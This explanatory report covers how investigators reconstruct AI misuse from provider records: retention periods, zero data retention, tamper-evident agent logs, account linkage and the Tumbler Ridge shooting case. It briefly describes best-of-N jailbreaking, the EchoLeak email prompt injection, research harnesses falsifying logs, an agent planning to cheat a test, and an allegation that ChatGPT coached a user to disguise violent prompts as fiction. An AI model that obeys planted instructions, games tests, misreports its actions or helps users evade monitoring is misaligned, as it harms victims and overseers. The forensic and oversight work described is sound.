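# Investigating misuse after the fact from AI deployment records

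## What AI providers record and how long they keep it

Investigating AI misuse after the fact means using stored records to work out who used an AI system, what they did with it, over what period and through which accounts. As in other branches of digital forensics, investigators can reconstruct only what a computer recorded and nobody has deleted.

Most people use large AI models as a hosted service, in which the user's words travel over the internet to a model in a data centre and the answer comes back the same way. The company that runs the service, the provider, can therefore copy everything sent in either direction. How much it copies and how long it keeps the copies depend on the product, the contract and, since the summer of 2026, the model the customer picks. The three providers that matter most here are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models;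 and Google, which makes Gemini.

Consumers use these models through chat apps. Businesses more often write software that sends requests through an API (application programming interface). The software identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that gives it access to a model and lets the provider bill the key's owner. Programmers also use coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which let the model read files, run commands and work through many steps without a new instruction for each.

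### One request, step by step

A programmer needs an account to use a coding agent, so the provider has records before the first prompt is sent. For API customers, Anthropic's *API and data retention* mentions names, email addresses, phone numbers, billing data and support tickets. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also mention billing history, authentication details, device identifiers and IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection).

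When a request arrives, the provider can record the time, the IP address it came from and the software that sent it. Consumer apps collect more. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google collects the type and settings of the user's device and browser, the operating system, and a general location, which it may infer from the IP address or from the home and work addresses in the user's Google account.

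The programmer's question is only part of what the model receives. Scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects the model to its users and tools, adds a system prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, along with any material the agent has fetched. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) define an agent's activity log as a record of all its inputs and outputs, and they want one for each component, including the scaffolding. Without these logs, an investigator who sees a bad result cannot tell whether the user asked for it or the agent followed an instruction planted in a web page.

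Safety classifiers also check the traffic. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that rates how likely a piece of text is to break a given rule. Its rating is a new record that did not come from the user.

Many models then write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Users often see little of this text, but a provider can store it. It can be very informative. For example, Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning plainly showed a plan to cheat on a test by skipping parts of it. They also warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer, so it is evidence about the model's behaviour but an unreliable guide to the cause.

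To look into the login page, the agent makes tool calls, which are instructions to open a file, run a command or fetch a page. Each call and its result may leave a record, and where that record ends up depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic runs its code execution tool in its own containers and keeps the container data for up to 30 days. Its tools for running commands, editing text and operating a computer run in the customer's environment. Screenshots and files stay there, and only the results that the model needs for its next step pass through the provider.

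The reply comes last, along with the number of tokens (word fragments) in and out, any safety filter that fired, and the charge to the account. Log granularity is how much of this information a provider records. It ranges from only a count of requests to the full content and every tool call.

If the firm has built its own chatbot on the API, the provider sees the firm's key and the text of the request, but the person typing may appear only in the firm's own records. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, a commercial customer is the "controller" of personal data in its prompts, meaning that it decides how to use the data, and Anthropic only processes the data on the customer's behalf.

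### Content, log metadata and classifier scores

Providers treat content and log metadata quite differently. Content is what the user and the model wrote, along with any accompanying files, reasoning and tool results. Log metadata is other data about the exchange, such as the time, account, network address, payment details and model version. Classifier scores are hard to classify as either, because they are derived from content but do not reproduce it. OpenAI counts classifier outputs as metadata derived from customer content.

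Different kinds of records expire at different times. When Anthropic's systems flag a consumer's chat as a violation of its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The same periods apply to business customers, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Someone investigating a flagged account four years later might therefore find that a classifier rated a conversation as dangerous on a certain day, but be unable to check whether the classifier was right.

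Log metadata has no such clear retention schedule. Google keeps some usage data, such as how often a person uses Gemini, until the person deletes their whole Google account. OpenAI classes account data, usage statistics and billing information as "system data" and does not restrict them to the storage region a customer chooses for content. None of the three companies gives a single retention period for network addresses, which may be the first records an investigator wants when trying to tie an account to a person.

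### How long the records last

A retention period is how long a provider keeps a record before deleting it. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and the Anthropic and Google notices already named give the periods in force for ordinary chats in late 2026. Google's *Additional usage policies* cover developers who use the Gemini API directly. Google publishes separate rules for its cloud platform, where businesses can also rent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Covered Models* adds a category for the company's most capable models, which are subject to extra conditions. The first models in this category were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026.

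| Provider and product | Default | Flagged content | After the user deletes | Training | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude consumer plans | Until the user deletes it | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 | Up to 30 days | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows it | No |
| Anthropic: Claude API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 | Up to 30 days for saved chats in other business products | Only with express permission | By approval |
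| Anthropic: Covered Models, for business customers | At least 30 days | Longer during a safety investigation | As for the product used | Only with express permission | Only under special arrangements |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT | Until the user deletes it; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal duties, no fixed period | Up to 30 days | No fixed period; de-identified chats escape deletion | No; for API customers |
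| OpenAI: API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; some stored data until deleted | Longer if law or protection from harm requires it | Varies by feature | Only if the customer opts in | By approval |
| Google: Gemini apps | 18 months, adjustable; 72 hours with activity saving off | Longer for security and abuse prevention, no fixed period | Chats that human reviewers have read stay up to 3 years | Reviewed chats up to 3 years | No |
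| Google: Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period | Not applicable | No use of abuse logs | None listed |
| Google: Cloud, ordinary models | No abuse log unless a classifier flags the prompt | Up to 90 days | Not applicable | No use of abuse logs | Customers with a master agreement are exempt from logging by default |
| Google: Cloud, "Advanced AI" from other makers | Up to 30 days, all prompts and replies | No separate period | Not applicable | No use of abuse logs | If the model's maker approves |

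If nothing flags a harmful request, its text may be deleted within 30 days on the Claude or OpenAI API, while the Gemini API would keep it for 55 days. A flagged prompt could be kept for 90 days if it went to an ordinary model on Google's cloud, and for two years at Anthropic. Whether investigators can read the text later therefore depends largely on whether a classifier flags it within seconds of being sent. This is a problem because the misuse that most needs investigating afterwards is often the misuse that no classifier caught.

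The older published figures mostly still hold. Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept data for 30 days by default and up to two years for detected violations, and both periods remain in its policy for business customers. But its developer documentation describes conversation content as "not retained by default", with Covered Models as the exception. The 30-day figure seems more likely to be right. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic tells customers who never had a zero-retention arrangement that the 30-day rule for its new models changes nothing for them, which makes sense only if it was already keeping their data for about that long.

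OpenAI's 30-day retention period for API abuse logs is also unchanged. So is Google's 90-day period for flagged prompts on the platform formerly called Vertex AI, but it now applies to customers on Google's standard online terms, while those with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. Google logs everything for up to 30 days, whether or not a classifier flags it, on models it designates "Advanced AI", which include every version of Claude Mythos and Fable and of OpenAI's GPT Astra and Sol. For a version of its own Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work, Google may keep prompts and replies for up to 30 days inside the customer's environment.

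The Gemini API's 55-day retention period is fairly recent for paying customers. Willison, in *Preview*, quotes a notice in which Google told developers that it would start logging their prompts and responses on 13 December 2024 to detect abuse and make legally required disclosures.

Records of a coding agent's work can last much longer than thirty days. Providers keep abuse logs to police misuse, but many features also store data that they need to work. OpenAI calls this data application state and keeps some of it until the customer deletes it. Anthropic likewise keeps transcripts from its hosted Managed Agents until they are deleted. When Anthropic's Compliance API, which businesses use for their own oversight, captures Claude Code sessions from employees' machines, those sessions are kept for six years by default. An investigator who asks only for the abuse logs could miss these longer-lasting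 records.

Some of the records kept longest are a weak basis for showing who misused a model. Anthropic may keep a copy of chats for five years for training, but that copy is de-identified. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to outside reviewers, then keeps them for up to three years. Such copies might still help somebody study how people misuse a model.

### Zero data retention

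Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's replies after answering, except in stated cases. Banks, hospitals and law firms want this because they must keep their own clients' information confidential. Anthropic and OpenAI require approval for it and offer it mainly to API customers.

Anthropic and OpenAI make different exceptions to zero retention. Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years, and it continues to keep the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI's standing exception is much narrower and covers images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI also reserves a power called Safety Retention, under which it may withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers to investigate or prevent severe risks, then store and read the content its classifiers flag.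 It notifies the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to a careless business but would also warn a malicious one.

Neither company's arrangement erases everything. Features that depend on storage, such as uploaded files or batch jobs, are excluded, and the definition doesn't cover billing records. The content is usually erased, so an investigator can show that an account was active on a given night but not what it was used for.

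In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention by default for its Covered Models. Its reason was that some attacks can only be detected by comparing many requests, which is impossible if each request is deleted once it is answered. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets past the model's refusals. Spying and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many requests that look harmless individually.

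Many regulated businesses could not accept the change, and both companies have since looked for alternatives. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems search for patterns across stored interactions. With zero retention, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and its staff cannot read the flagged text unless the customer shares it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar design in which the activity data can be stored in the customer's own cloud account, automated monitoring scans a rolling window of it, and alerts go to the customer's staff. In the meantime, Anthropic has let eligible customers use its Fable models with zero retention.

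These designs are better for investigators than plain zero retention, since a record exists for some time and somebody can read it. They also give the customer custody of that record. A bank whose API key was stolen has good reason to open its logs, but a customer who is the culprit will probably want to withhold them.

### Who investigates, and what each can reach

The provider's safety team usually starts with the most information. It can see content, log metadata and classifier scores, and it can compare different people's accounts, which hardly anyone else can do. Its access still has limits. Anthropic blocks its staff by default from reading conversations it holds under the Covered Models rule. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled path, for instance after a flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

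Sometimes the model's maker does not hold the records. When a business uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained data generally stays in that cloud, but customers using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Google's cloud must agree to share it with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Employers hold records too. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, qualifying organisations can set how long OpenAI keeps their data, and on work or school Google accounts, the organisation's administrator controls the Gemini settings. A firm investigating one of its own employees may therefore learn more, and sooner, than an outside investigator.

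To get evidence of AI use, police can serve a legal demand on the provider or seize the suspect's phone or laptop. Google lists compliance with enforceable government requests among its grounds for processing Gemini data. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave, places the evidence of use on the user's device, on the server or on both. The device may hold chat histories, cached replies, tool logs and settings files. It may also hold login details that give access to the data on the server.

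People suing an AI provider or one of its users can request records during the exchange of evidence before trial. A judge can also issue a preservation order, which requires the provider to keep records it would otherwise delete. Neither a request nor an order can recover records that have already been deleted. OpenAI faced both kinds of demand in its dispute with the New York Times.

Regulators can require a provider to report and explain an incident, but there is no settled practice yet for doing so. Ezell and colleagues point out that a 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for the chain of events behind an incident and a root cause analysis, but the EU had not yet described what information that analysis should be based on.

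A security firm hired by a victim starts with the attacked machines. It may recover malicious code, network connections and perhaps fragments of prompts, but it cannot look up the account that produced them without the provider's help. Journalists have even less to work with. They rely on interviews, court filings, whatever the provider publishes, and conversations that users share. Ezell and colleagues found that the main public incident databases draw on news articles or voluntary reports and lack activity logs. Users can report a bad conversation to OpenAI by its identification number, but only OpenAI can look up that number.

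All of this assumes that the user reaches the model through a provider. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The prompts never leave the user's machine, so the developer has no log to hand over. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways of governing AI models in use and found that fifteen already had a commercial technical basis, but it drew those ratings from commercial providers and treated local use as a limit on the methods' reach. An investigator needs the computer itself if the user owned it, but if the user rented the hardware, the rental company may at least have usage and billing records. Staeves and colleagues note that these may be the only evidence left when the model itself is out of reach.

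## What a reconstruction needs

Once investigators have the records, they have to turn them into an account of events that other people can check. The account has to answer five questions: what the user did, when they did it, who they were, how much the model helped, and what happened outside the AI system as a result. Each answer depends on different records, so an investigation can answer one question well and make no progress on another.

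| Question | Records that answer it | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user do? | Prompts, uploaded files, tool calls and tool results, in full | Only flagged exchanges survive |
| When? | A timestamp on every exchange, the sign-up date, the order of steps within a session | The earliest activity has expired |
| Who was it? | Account details, payment data, network addresses, API keys, traces on a suspect's device | One person has several accounts, or several people share one |
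| How much did the model help? | Replies, refusals, reasoning, the system prompt, the exact model version | The provider has since changed the model |
| What happened outside? | Tool results, plus logs from victims, banks, mail servers or hosting firms | Nobody has matched the two sets of records |

How much the model helped is probably the easiest of these to misjudge. A prompt shows only what somebody asked for. A person who asked for working malware may have received a refusal, a textbook paragraph or a finished program, so the investigator also needs the replies. It also helps to know what the person could have done with a search engine, but activity logs don't contain that.

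Investigators usually need someone else's records to establish what happened outside the AI system. A tool call shows that an agent sent a command to a server, and the result shows what came back. Investigators need the victim's own network logs to determine whether files then left the victim's network.

### A framework for agent failures

A good starting point is the list of information needs that Ezell and colleagues published in August 2025. They first sort causes into three kinds. System factors are choices in training and design, such as a badly worded system prompt. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent had. Cognitive errors are visible breakdowns in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted (the term doesn't assume a human-like mind). For example, an agent might email private data to a stranger because a web page contained an instruction to do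 so. Weak filtering of inputs is a system factor, the malicious page is a contextual factor, and mistaking the planted command for the user's request is a cognitive error.

The paper's table lists eighteen kinds of information and shows which of the three kinds of cause each helps investigate. Seven belong to the activity log, four concern the system and access to it, and seven concern the agent's tools. Most help with only one kind of cause, but five help with all three: the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, the log metadata, the system's settings at the time, and access to the model itself. The last two are mainly useful for re-running the incident.

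Ezell and colleagues suggest that an incident report could include a redacted log, while the developer should by default store the full component logs, with timestamps, location data, and anonymised identifiers for the user and session. For tools, they also want a record of whether the agent gained access with the user's password, the developer's password, or an account it opened itself. They propose that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an investigation needs more time. Where agents do riskier work, such as making financial decisions, developers could keep logs longer from the outset.

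They try the framework on EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It let an attacker send an email with hidden instructions and get the assistant to reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything. From public advisories, the researchers could tell that Copilot's filters had missed the malicious text, but not whether the model had failed to recognise the hidden command as hostile or had recognised it and obeyed anyway. To determine that, they would have needed the email as the system received it, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning, none of which were public.

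The framework fits misuse less well because it is meant to explain why an agent failed. When a criminal uses an agent, the agent may have worked perfectly. User prompts, which the table lists only as evidence about context, then become the main evidence of what the person wanted.

The framework also offers little help with linking accounts. An anonymised user identifier lets an investigator group one account's sessions, but a person who opens a second account gets a second identifier. Linking the two accounts requires payment details, phone numbers, network addresses or device traces. The recommended log metadata includes almost nothing of this sort apart from location data.

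### What different investigators can conclude

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) organises the subject by what an investigator can access. An investigator with white-box access has the model's weights and training data. One with grey-box access has the records of a deployment, such as prompts, logs, tool traces and the documents the system searches, but not the model itself. One with black-box access sees only inputs, outputs and timing.

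Their running example is an invented financial firm whose AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider traces the steering to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm can show that a suspect document in its search store doesn't reproduce the behaviour on its own and that its policy checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can show only that the harmful behaviour was systematic, and by then the provider has updated the model.

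This ranking is better suited to investigating a model's faults than its misuse, because weights and training data reveal almost nothing about who typed a prompt. A provider that deleted a customer's content under zero data retention still has white-box access to its own model, but it may know less about the misuse than anyone who has the customer's laptop.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. Memory on the chips running the model is lost first, sometimes within a single request. Next is the assembled context window, the full text the model received, which is lost when the request ends unless somebody logs it. Service logs last longer, and weights and training data last longest. The provider holds most of the durable evidence, while the party that first notices the harm has to rely on the short-lived kind. For misuse, the context window and the logs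 matter most, and both survive only if somebody arranged beforehand to keep them.

A provider may also update or retire a hosted model between the incident and the investigation, so an investigator who replays an old prompt may be testing a different system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the field lacks "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the model version, settings, retrieved documents and serving conditions that produced it. A version name in a log is weaker evidence, because an outsider has to trust whoever wrote it. Even the right version can give a different reply to the same prompt, because model output is usually partly random. The stored reply is therefore much better evidence of what a user received than any rerun.

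Investigators are somewhat better placed to answer questions about the user. Staeves and colleagues paired questions that arise in AI-related crimes with the traces investigators might use to answer them, and judged whether current techniques were good enough. They concluded that established methods can recover and analyse evidence of a user's interactions and intent, and of what the AI did. Linking a particular action by the AI to a particular user input is harder, because investigators can get the records but need new ways to analyse them. They need that link to hold a person responsible for an agent's action, so the gap matters more as agents work for longer without instructions.

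They seem too confident about intent. People sometimes state their plans in a chat, but as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a logged click on an approval button does not show what the person understood or meant, even when the records are complete.

### Checking that a log is true and complete

Most technical protections for logs guard against later tampering. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Someone who controls the entire log can still rewrite it from the beginning and compute new hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, therefore lets operators store the latest hash somewhere else, where it would expose a rewrite. It also erases old content but keeps the content's hash in the chain, so an investigator could still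 prove that a decision was made and what its outcome was.

None of this shows that the log was complete in the first place. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident logging system, lists completeness as a non-goal.

The harness, the program that runs an agent's tools, usually writes the agent's log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one harness falsify its own record as it worked, leaving out a model reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. All 28 records passed the harness's hash-chain check. The researchers also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

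Software also loses records when no one is trying to hide anything. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left tool calls out of its record on 19 of 28 runs with one model. When the model sent several calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, so the log looked orderly despite the missing calls.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal altered records. The researchers changed one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to spot the altered copies. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the clean ones, so its flags were weak evidence of alteration. The human panel flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

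Dai and colleagues detected alterations to a harness's record by comparing it with a second record outside the harness's control. The second record logged the traffic between harness and model, along with the processes and file changes on the machine. Anything that appeared only in the second record had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything that appeared only in the harness's record had been invented or rewritten. Using rules fixed beforehand, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and had no false alarms on 84 clean records. The runs lasted seven minutes at most, so a months-long intrusion might well be harder to check.

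In a misuse case, the provider's activity log can serve as this second record. A suspect who controls the computer an agent runs on can edit its files, but not the provider's log. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every copy matched their ledger byte for byte. The provider's log covers only what passed to or from the model. If an agent's last command wiped a disk and the output never went back to the model, the evidence that the command worked is on the machine. Under zero data retention, most of the provider's log is gone too.

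How much a gap matters depends on the claim. Zhao asks anyone making a claim about an agent to specify in advance the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The verdict is then supported, contradicted or undecidable. In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. One email in the mail server's log contradicts the claim because the approval log is complete and contains no matching approval.

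For another email, the firm has lost the approval log for the relevant hour. The verdict is undecidable, because the email may have been approved even though no surviving record shows it. The mail server also lists four emails, while the agent's signed log has only three, even though its signature verifies. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account, and the surviving records aren't enough to determine which.

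Zhao proves the general point by comparing two histories, one in which the agent broke the rule and left this out of its log, and one in which it never broke the rule. The log is the same in both, so no method that reads only that log can tell them apart, however strong the log's signature is.

One authentic exchange can prove that someone used an account to ask for help with a phishing email. Proving that this happened only once, or that the provider has found all of a suspect's accounts, requires evidence that the records are complete. Claims of the second kind deserve more suspicion than they usually get.

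Reconstruction also depends on preserving the links between records. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws on 64 cases from agents working in a simulated bank. Each agent had cited its sources by labels such as "in-3", and a separate table connected the labels to actual records. The researchers removed the table and asked two AI models to identify the record each agent had cited. In 28 cases, nobody could tell without the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named a source in 26 of these and guessed correctly in 22. With the table restored, it gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28.

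A correct guess is a problem in an investigation because it looks like a finding. Agreement between readers doesn't rule out guessing, because in 11 of the 64 cases both models gave the same correct answer without support. A simple matching program made no such errors. Police could face the same problem if a provider hands over chats without the identifiers that connect them to sessions, files and API keys.

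The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, from December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. As Zhao notes, the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. An ordinary chatbot that somebody misuses may also fall outside the high-risk category.

### How much a retention period saves

Investigators can't use a log that the provider has deleted, however complete it was. In a hypothetical case, someone misuses a model by the same amount every day from day 1 to day 120, and nobody notices at the time. On day 140, the provider stops deleting the records it still has.

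The discovery lag is the time between an act of misuse and when someone starts to preserve or examine its records. Here it ranges from 139 days for the first act to 20 days for the last. An act's records survive only if its discovery lag is shorter than the retention period.

| Retention period | Records still there on day 140 | Misuse saved | Share of the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Days 111 to 140 | Days 111 to 120 | 8% |
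| 90 days | Days 51 to 140 | Days 51 to 120 | 58% |
| 180 days | Everything | Days 1 to 120 | 100% |

When the retention period is short, even a small delay can lose much of the evidence. With 30-day retention, a provider that froze the records on day 121 would preserve records of 29 days of misuse instead of 10, while one that waited until day 150 would preserve none.

The surviving records are also the latest ones, which may not be the most useful. A person's first prompts may show what they were planning, because they had not yet learned to word requests carefully.

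Providers keep flagged content for longer. Suppose a classifier had flagged 5% of the requests, spread evenly over the 120 days. With 30-day retention for everything else, the investigator would have the last ten days in full and 5% of the other 110, or about 13% of the activity. If the classifier had flagged nothing, the share would stay at 8%, however long the provider kept flagged content. A single early flag could still be very useful, since it would date the start of the misuse and might prompt someone to investigate sooner.

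Relying on that flag would be unwise. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Those incidents were problems with running a service, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to misuse, but it suggests that automated detection misses a good deal even when nobody is trying to evade it.

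Sidhu and colleagues also acknowledge that collecting less personal data can leave logs too coarse to trace what happened. A longer retention period for everyone would have saved all 120 days in the example, but only by keeping every innocent user's chats. Ezell and colleagues propose extending retention once an investigation needs it, which intrudes less on privacy but can't recover the logs from days 1 to 110 if the investigation begins on day 140.

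### Linking accounts

A reconstruction based on one account's records is incomplete if the suspect used several accounts. Finding the others requires account linkage, which is the inference that two or more accounts or sessions belong to the same person or organisation. A false match links an unrelated person's account to the one under investigation, and may lead someone to read that person's private chats. A large provider has so many accounts that even a very accurate linkage rule produces many false matches.

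Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, 5 of which belong to the suspect. A rule that compares network and device details with those of a known account finds all 5, but also wrongly matches one in a million unrelated accounts, or about 100. An account picked at random from the resulting list of about 105 has less than a 5% chance of being the suspect's.

A second, independent signal, perhaps a payment detail, might wrongly match one unrelated account in a thousand. If the provider requires both signals to match, the expected number of false matches falls from 100 to 0.1. It could search for ten different suspects this way and expect to match about one innocent account in total. This assumes that the second signal also picks up all 5 of the suspect's accounts, which a careful suspect would try to prevent.

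*A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) sets out a general method for deciding whether records in two files describe the same person. For each piece of information, m is the probability that the records agree if they belong to the same person, and u is the probability that they agree if they belong to different people. Agreement adds log2(m/u) to the total weight, and disagreement adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Each extra point of weight doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person.

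The values below are invented too, and this time they allow for a suspect who sometimes changes devices or cards.

| Signal | m | u | Weight if the accounts agree | Weight if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and device details | 0.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | +19.6 | −2.3 |
| Payment detail | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | +9.0 | −1.0 |
| Home town | 0.95 | 1 in 1,000 | +9.9 | −4.3 |

A different payment detail is only weak evidence against a match, because the suspect could easily have two cards. A different home town is stronger evidence. Before any comparison, the odds that a randomly chosen account belongs to the suspect are 5 in 100 million, and they would have to double about 24 times to become even. Each point of evidence doubles the odds once. Matching network and device details add 19.6 points, so the account is still more likely to belong to someone else. A matching payment detail brings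 the total to 28.6 points and the odds to about 20 to 1 in favour of a match.

Simply counting matching fields treats every field as equally informative. With this method, one miscoded value can also make a correct link fail despite perfect evidence elsewhere, or cause an incorrect link, according to the Statistical Society of Canada.

Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds to classify pairs of records. A pair above the upper threshold is a match, a pair below the lower one is not, and people review those in between by hand. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) recounts their result that, for fixed error rates, this rule minimises the chance that a pair needs manual review. The middle category is valuable in a misuse case, where "insufficient evidence" is often the right answer.

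Adding the weights is justified only if the signals are independent given whether the two accounts share an owner. According to *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016), researchers commonly assume this independence because they typically can't estimate a model that allows for every possible dependence.

The independence assumption fails when people share a network. In the table, a matching home town looks like slightly better evidence than a matching payment detail. But suppose the suspect is a student, and the 100 innocent accounts that passed the network and device test belong to people on the same campus. If 90 of them live in the same town as the suspect, checking the town removes only 10 accounts and leaves 90, where the calculation that assumed independence predicted 0.1. Once the network matches, a matching town adds about 0.1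 points instead of 9.9.

Offices and mobile networks can cause the same problem, as can VPNs, which route many customers' traffic through shared addresses. People who share a VPN address may live on different continents, so a matching address may show only that they use the same VPN service.

*Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) lists several methods that model the dependence between signals or test the assumption that they are independent. For an investigator, the simplest precaution is to look for a signal from a different source, such as a payment record to use alongside a network address.

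*Analysis of Linked Files* also notes that the original method judges each pair of records separately, so one record can end up with several matches. This is a hazard when investigators group accounts by following links from one to the next, because a single false match can add an innocent person's account and then everything correctly linked to it.

Investigators can group accounts correctly and still not know who used them. Five accounts might lead to one family computer, or to an office API key that a dozen employees share. Attribution, the judgement that a particular person or organisation was behind the activity, then depends on evidence of who was using the computer or key at the time.

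## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the second ChatGPT account

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. She had two ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI had closed one about eight months before the attack, but it found the other only after her name became public.

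### From the ban to the courtroom

Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Detected Canada Mass Shooting Plot in Advance* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Van Rootselaar spent several days in June 2025 writing scenarios about gun violence. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not report it, which OpenAI said was because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

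The public learned of this when the Journal published its story on 20 February 2026, ten days after the attack. OpenAI then confirmed that it had considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). By that time OpenAI had contacted the RCMP about the shooter, as a police spokesman confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

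Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting, and on 26 February the company followed up with a letter to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. In the letter, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the second account and said the company had given it to the police after finding it. She also wrote that under its newer rules, OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if it were discovered today. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

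Families of the dead and injured sued OpenAI in California on 29 April, alleging negligence (Brumfiel, 2026, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*). *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (OECD, 2026) counted thirty-seven suits by early September. OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*), and the province of British Columbia then filed its own suit. On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the chats made public, and the unredacted complaints appeared on 8 December. The court has not ruled on whether OpenAI is liable and will hear the company's latest motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027.

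### Statements, allegations and chats

Most of what newspapers now report about the chats comes from the complaints, which contain only what the plaintiffs chose to include. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes both an amended complaint and the motion OpenAI filed two days before it. The table compares the two positions with what someone could learn from the chats alone.

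| Issue | OpenAI's position | Plaintiffs' allegation | What the chats can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The June 2025 review | Reviewers found no credible and imminent planning | OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the RCMP, and the company rejected this twice | What reviewers could have read, but not who decided or why |
| The motive for not referring | Valuation, public image and a stock market listing played no part, and Altman was not involved | Concern for reputation and valuation influenced the decision | Nothing |
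| The second account | OpenAI found it after the shooter's name became public | ChatGPT advised her on it to present violent prompts as fiction | What she asked, what ChatGPT replied and when |
| ChatGPT's behaviour | It declined more than 1,800 prompts and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times | It went on engaging with violent planning until the day of the attack | Both, if somebody reads the logs in full |
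| The target | More than 10,000 messages contain no mention of the school or any plaintiff | She discussed attacking other places | Which places she named, and when |

The chats therefore can't confirm the most damaging allegation, which is about the rejected recommendations. Proving it would take the reviewers' notes, messages between staff and a record of who made the final decision. McQue (2026), in *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection*, likewise reports from the filings that OpenAI did not alert the authorities despite internal warnings.

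The chats show that she told ChatGPT about violent thoughts well before the ban. *'Barbie with a body count'* (Johnson, 2026) dates one such exchange to the spring of 2025. If it took place on the first account, OpenAI's reviewers could have read it in June. The article dates another exchange to six months before the attack, or about August 2025. OpenAI had closed the first account by then, so this exchange probably took place on the second. It can't be used to assess whether the reviewers judged the first account correctly.

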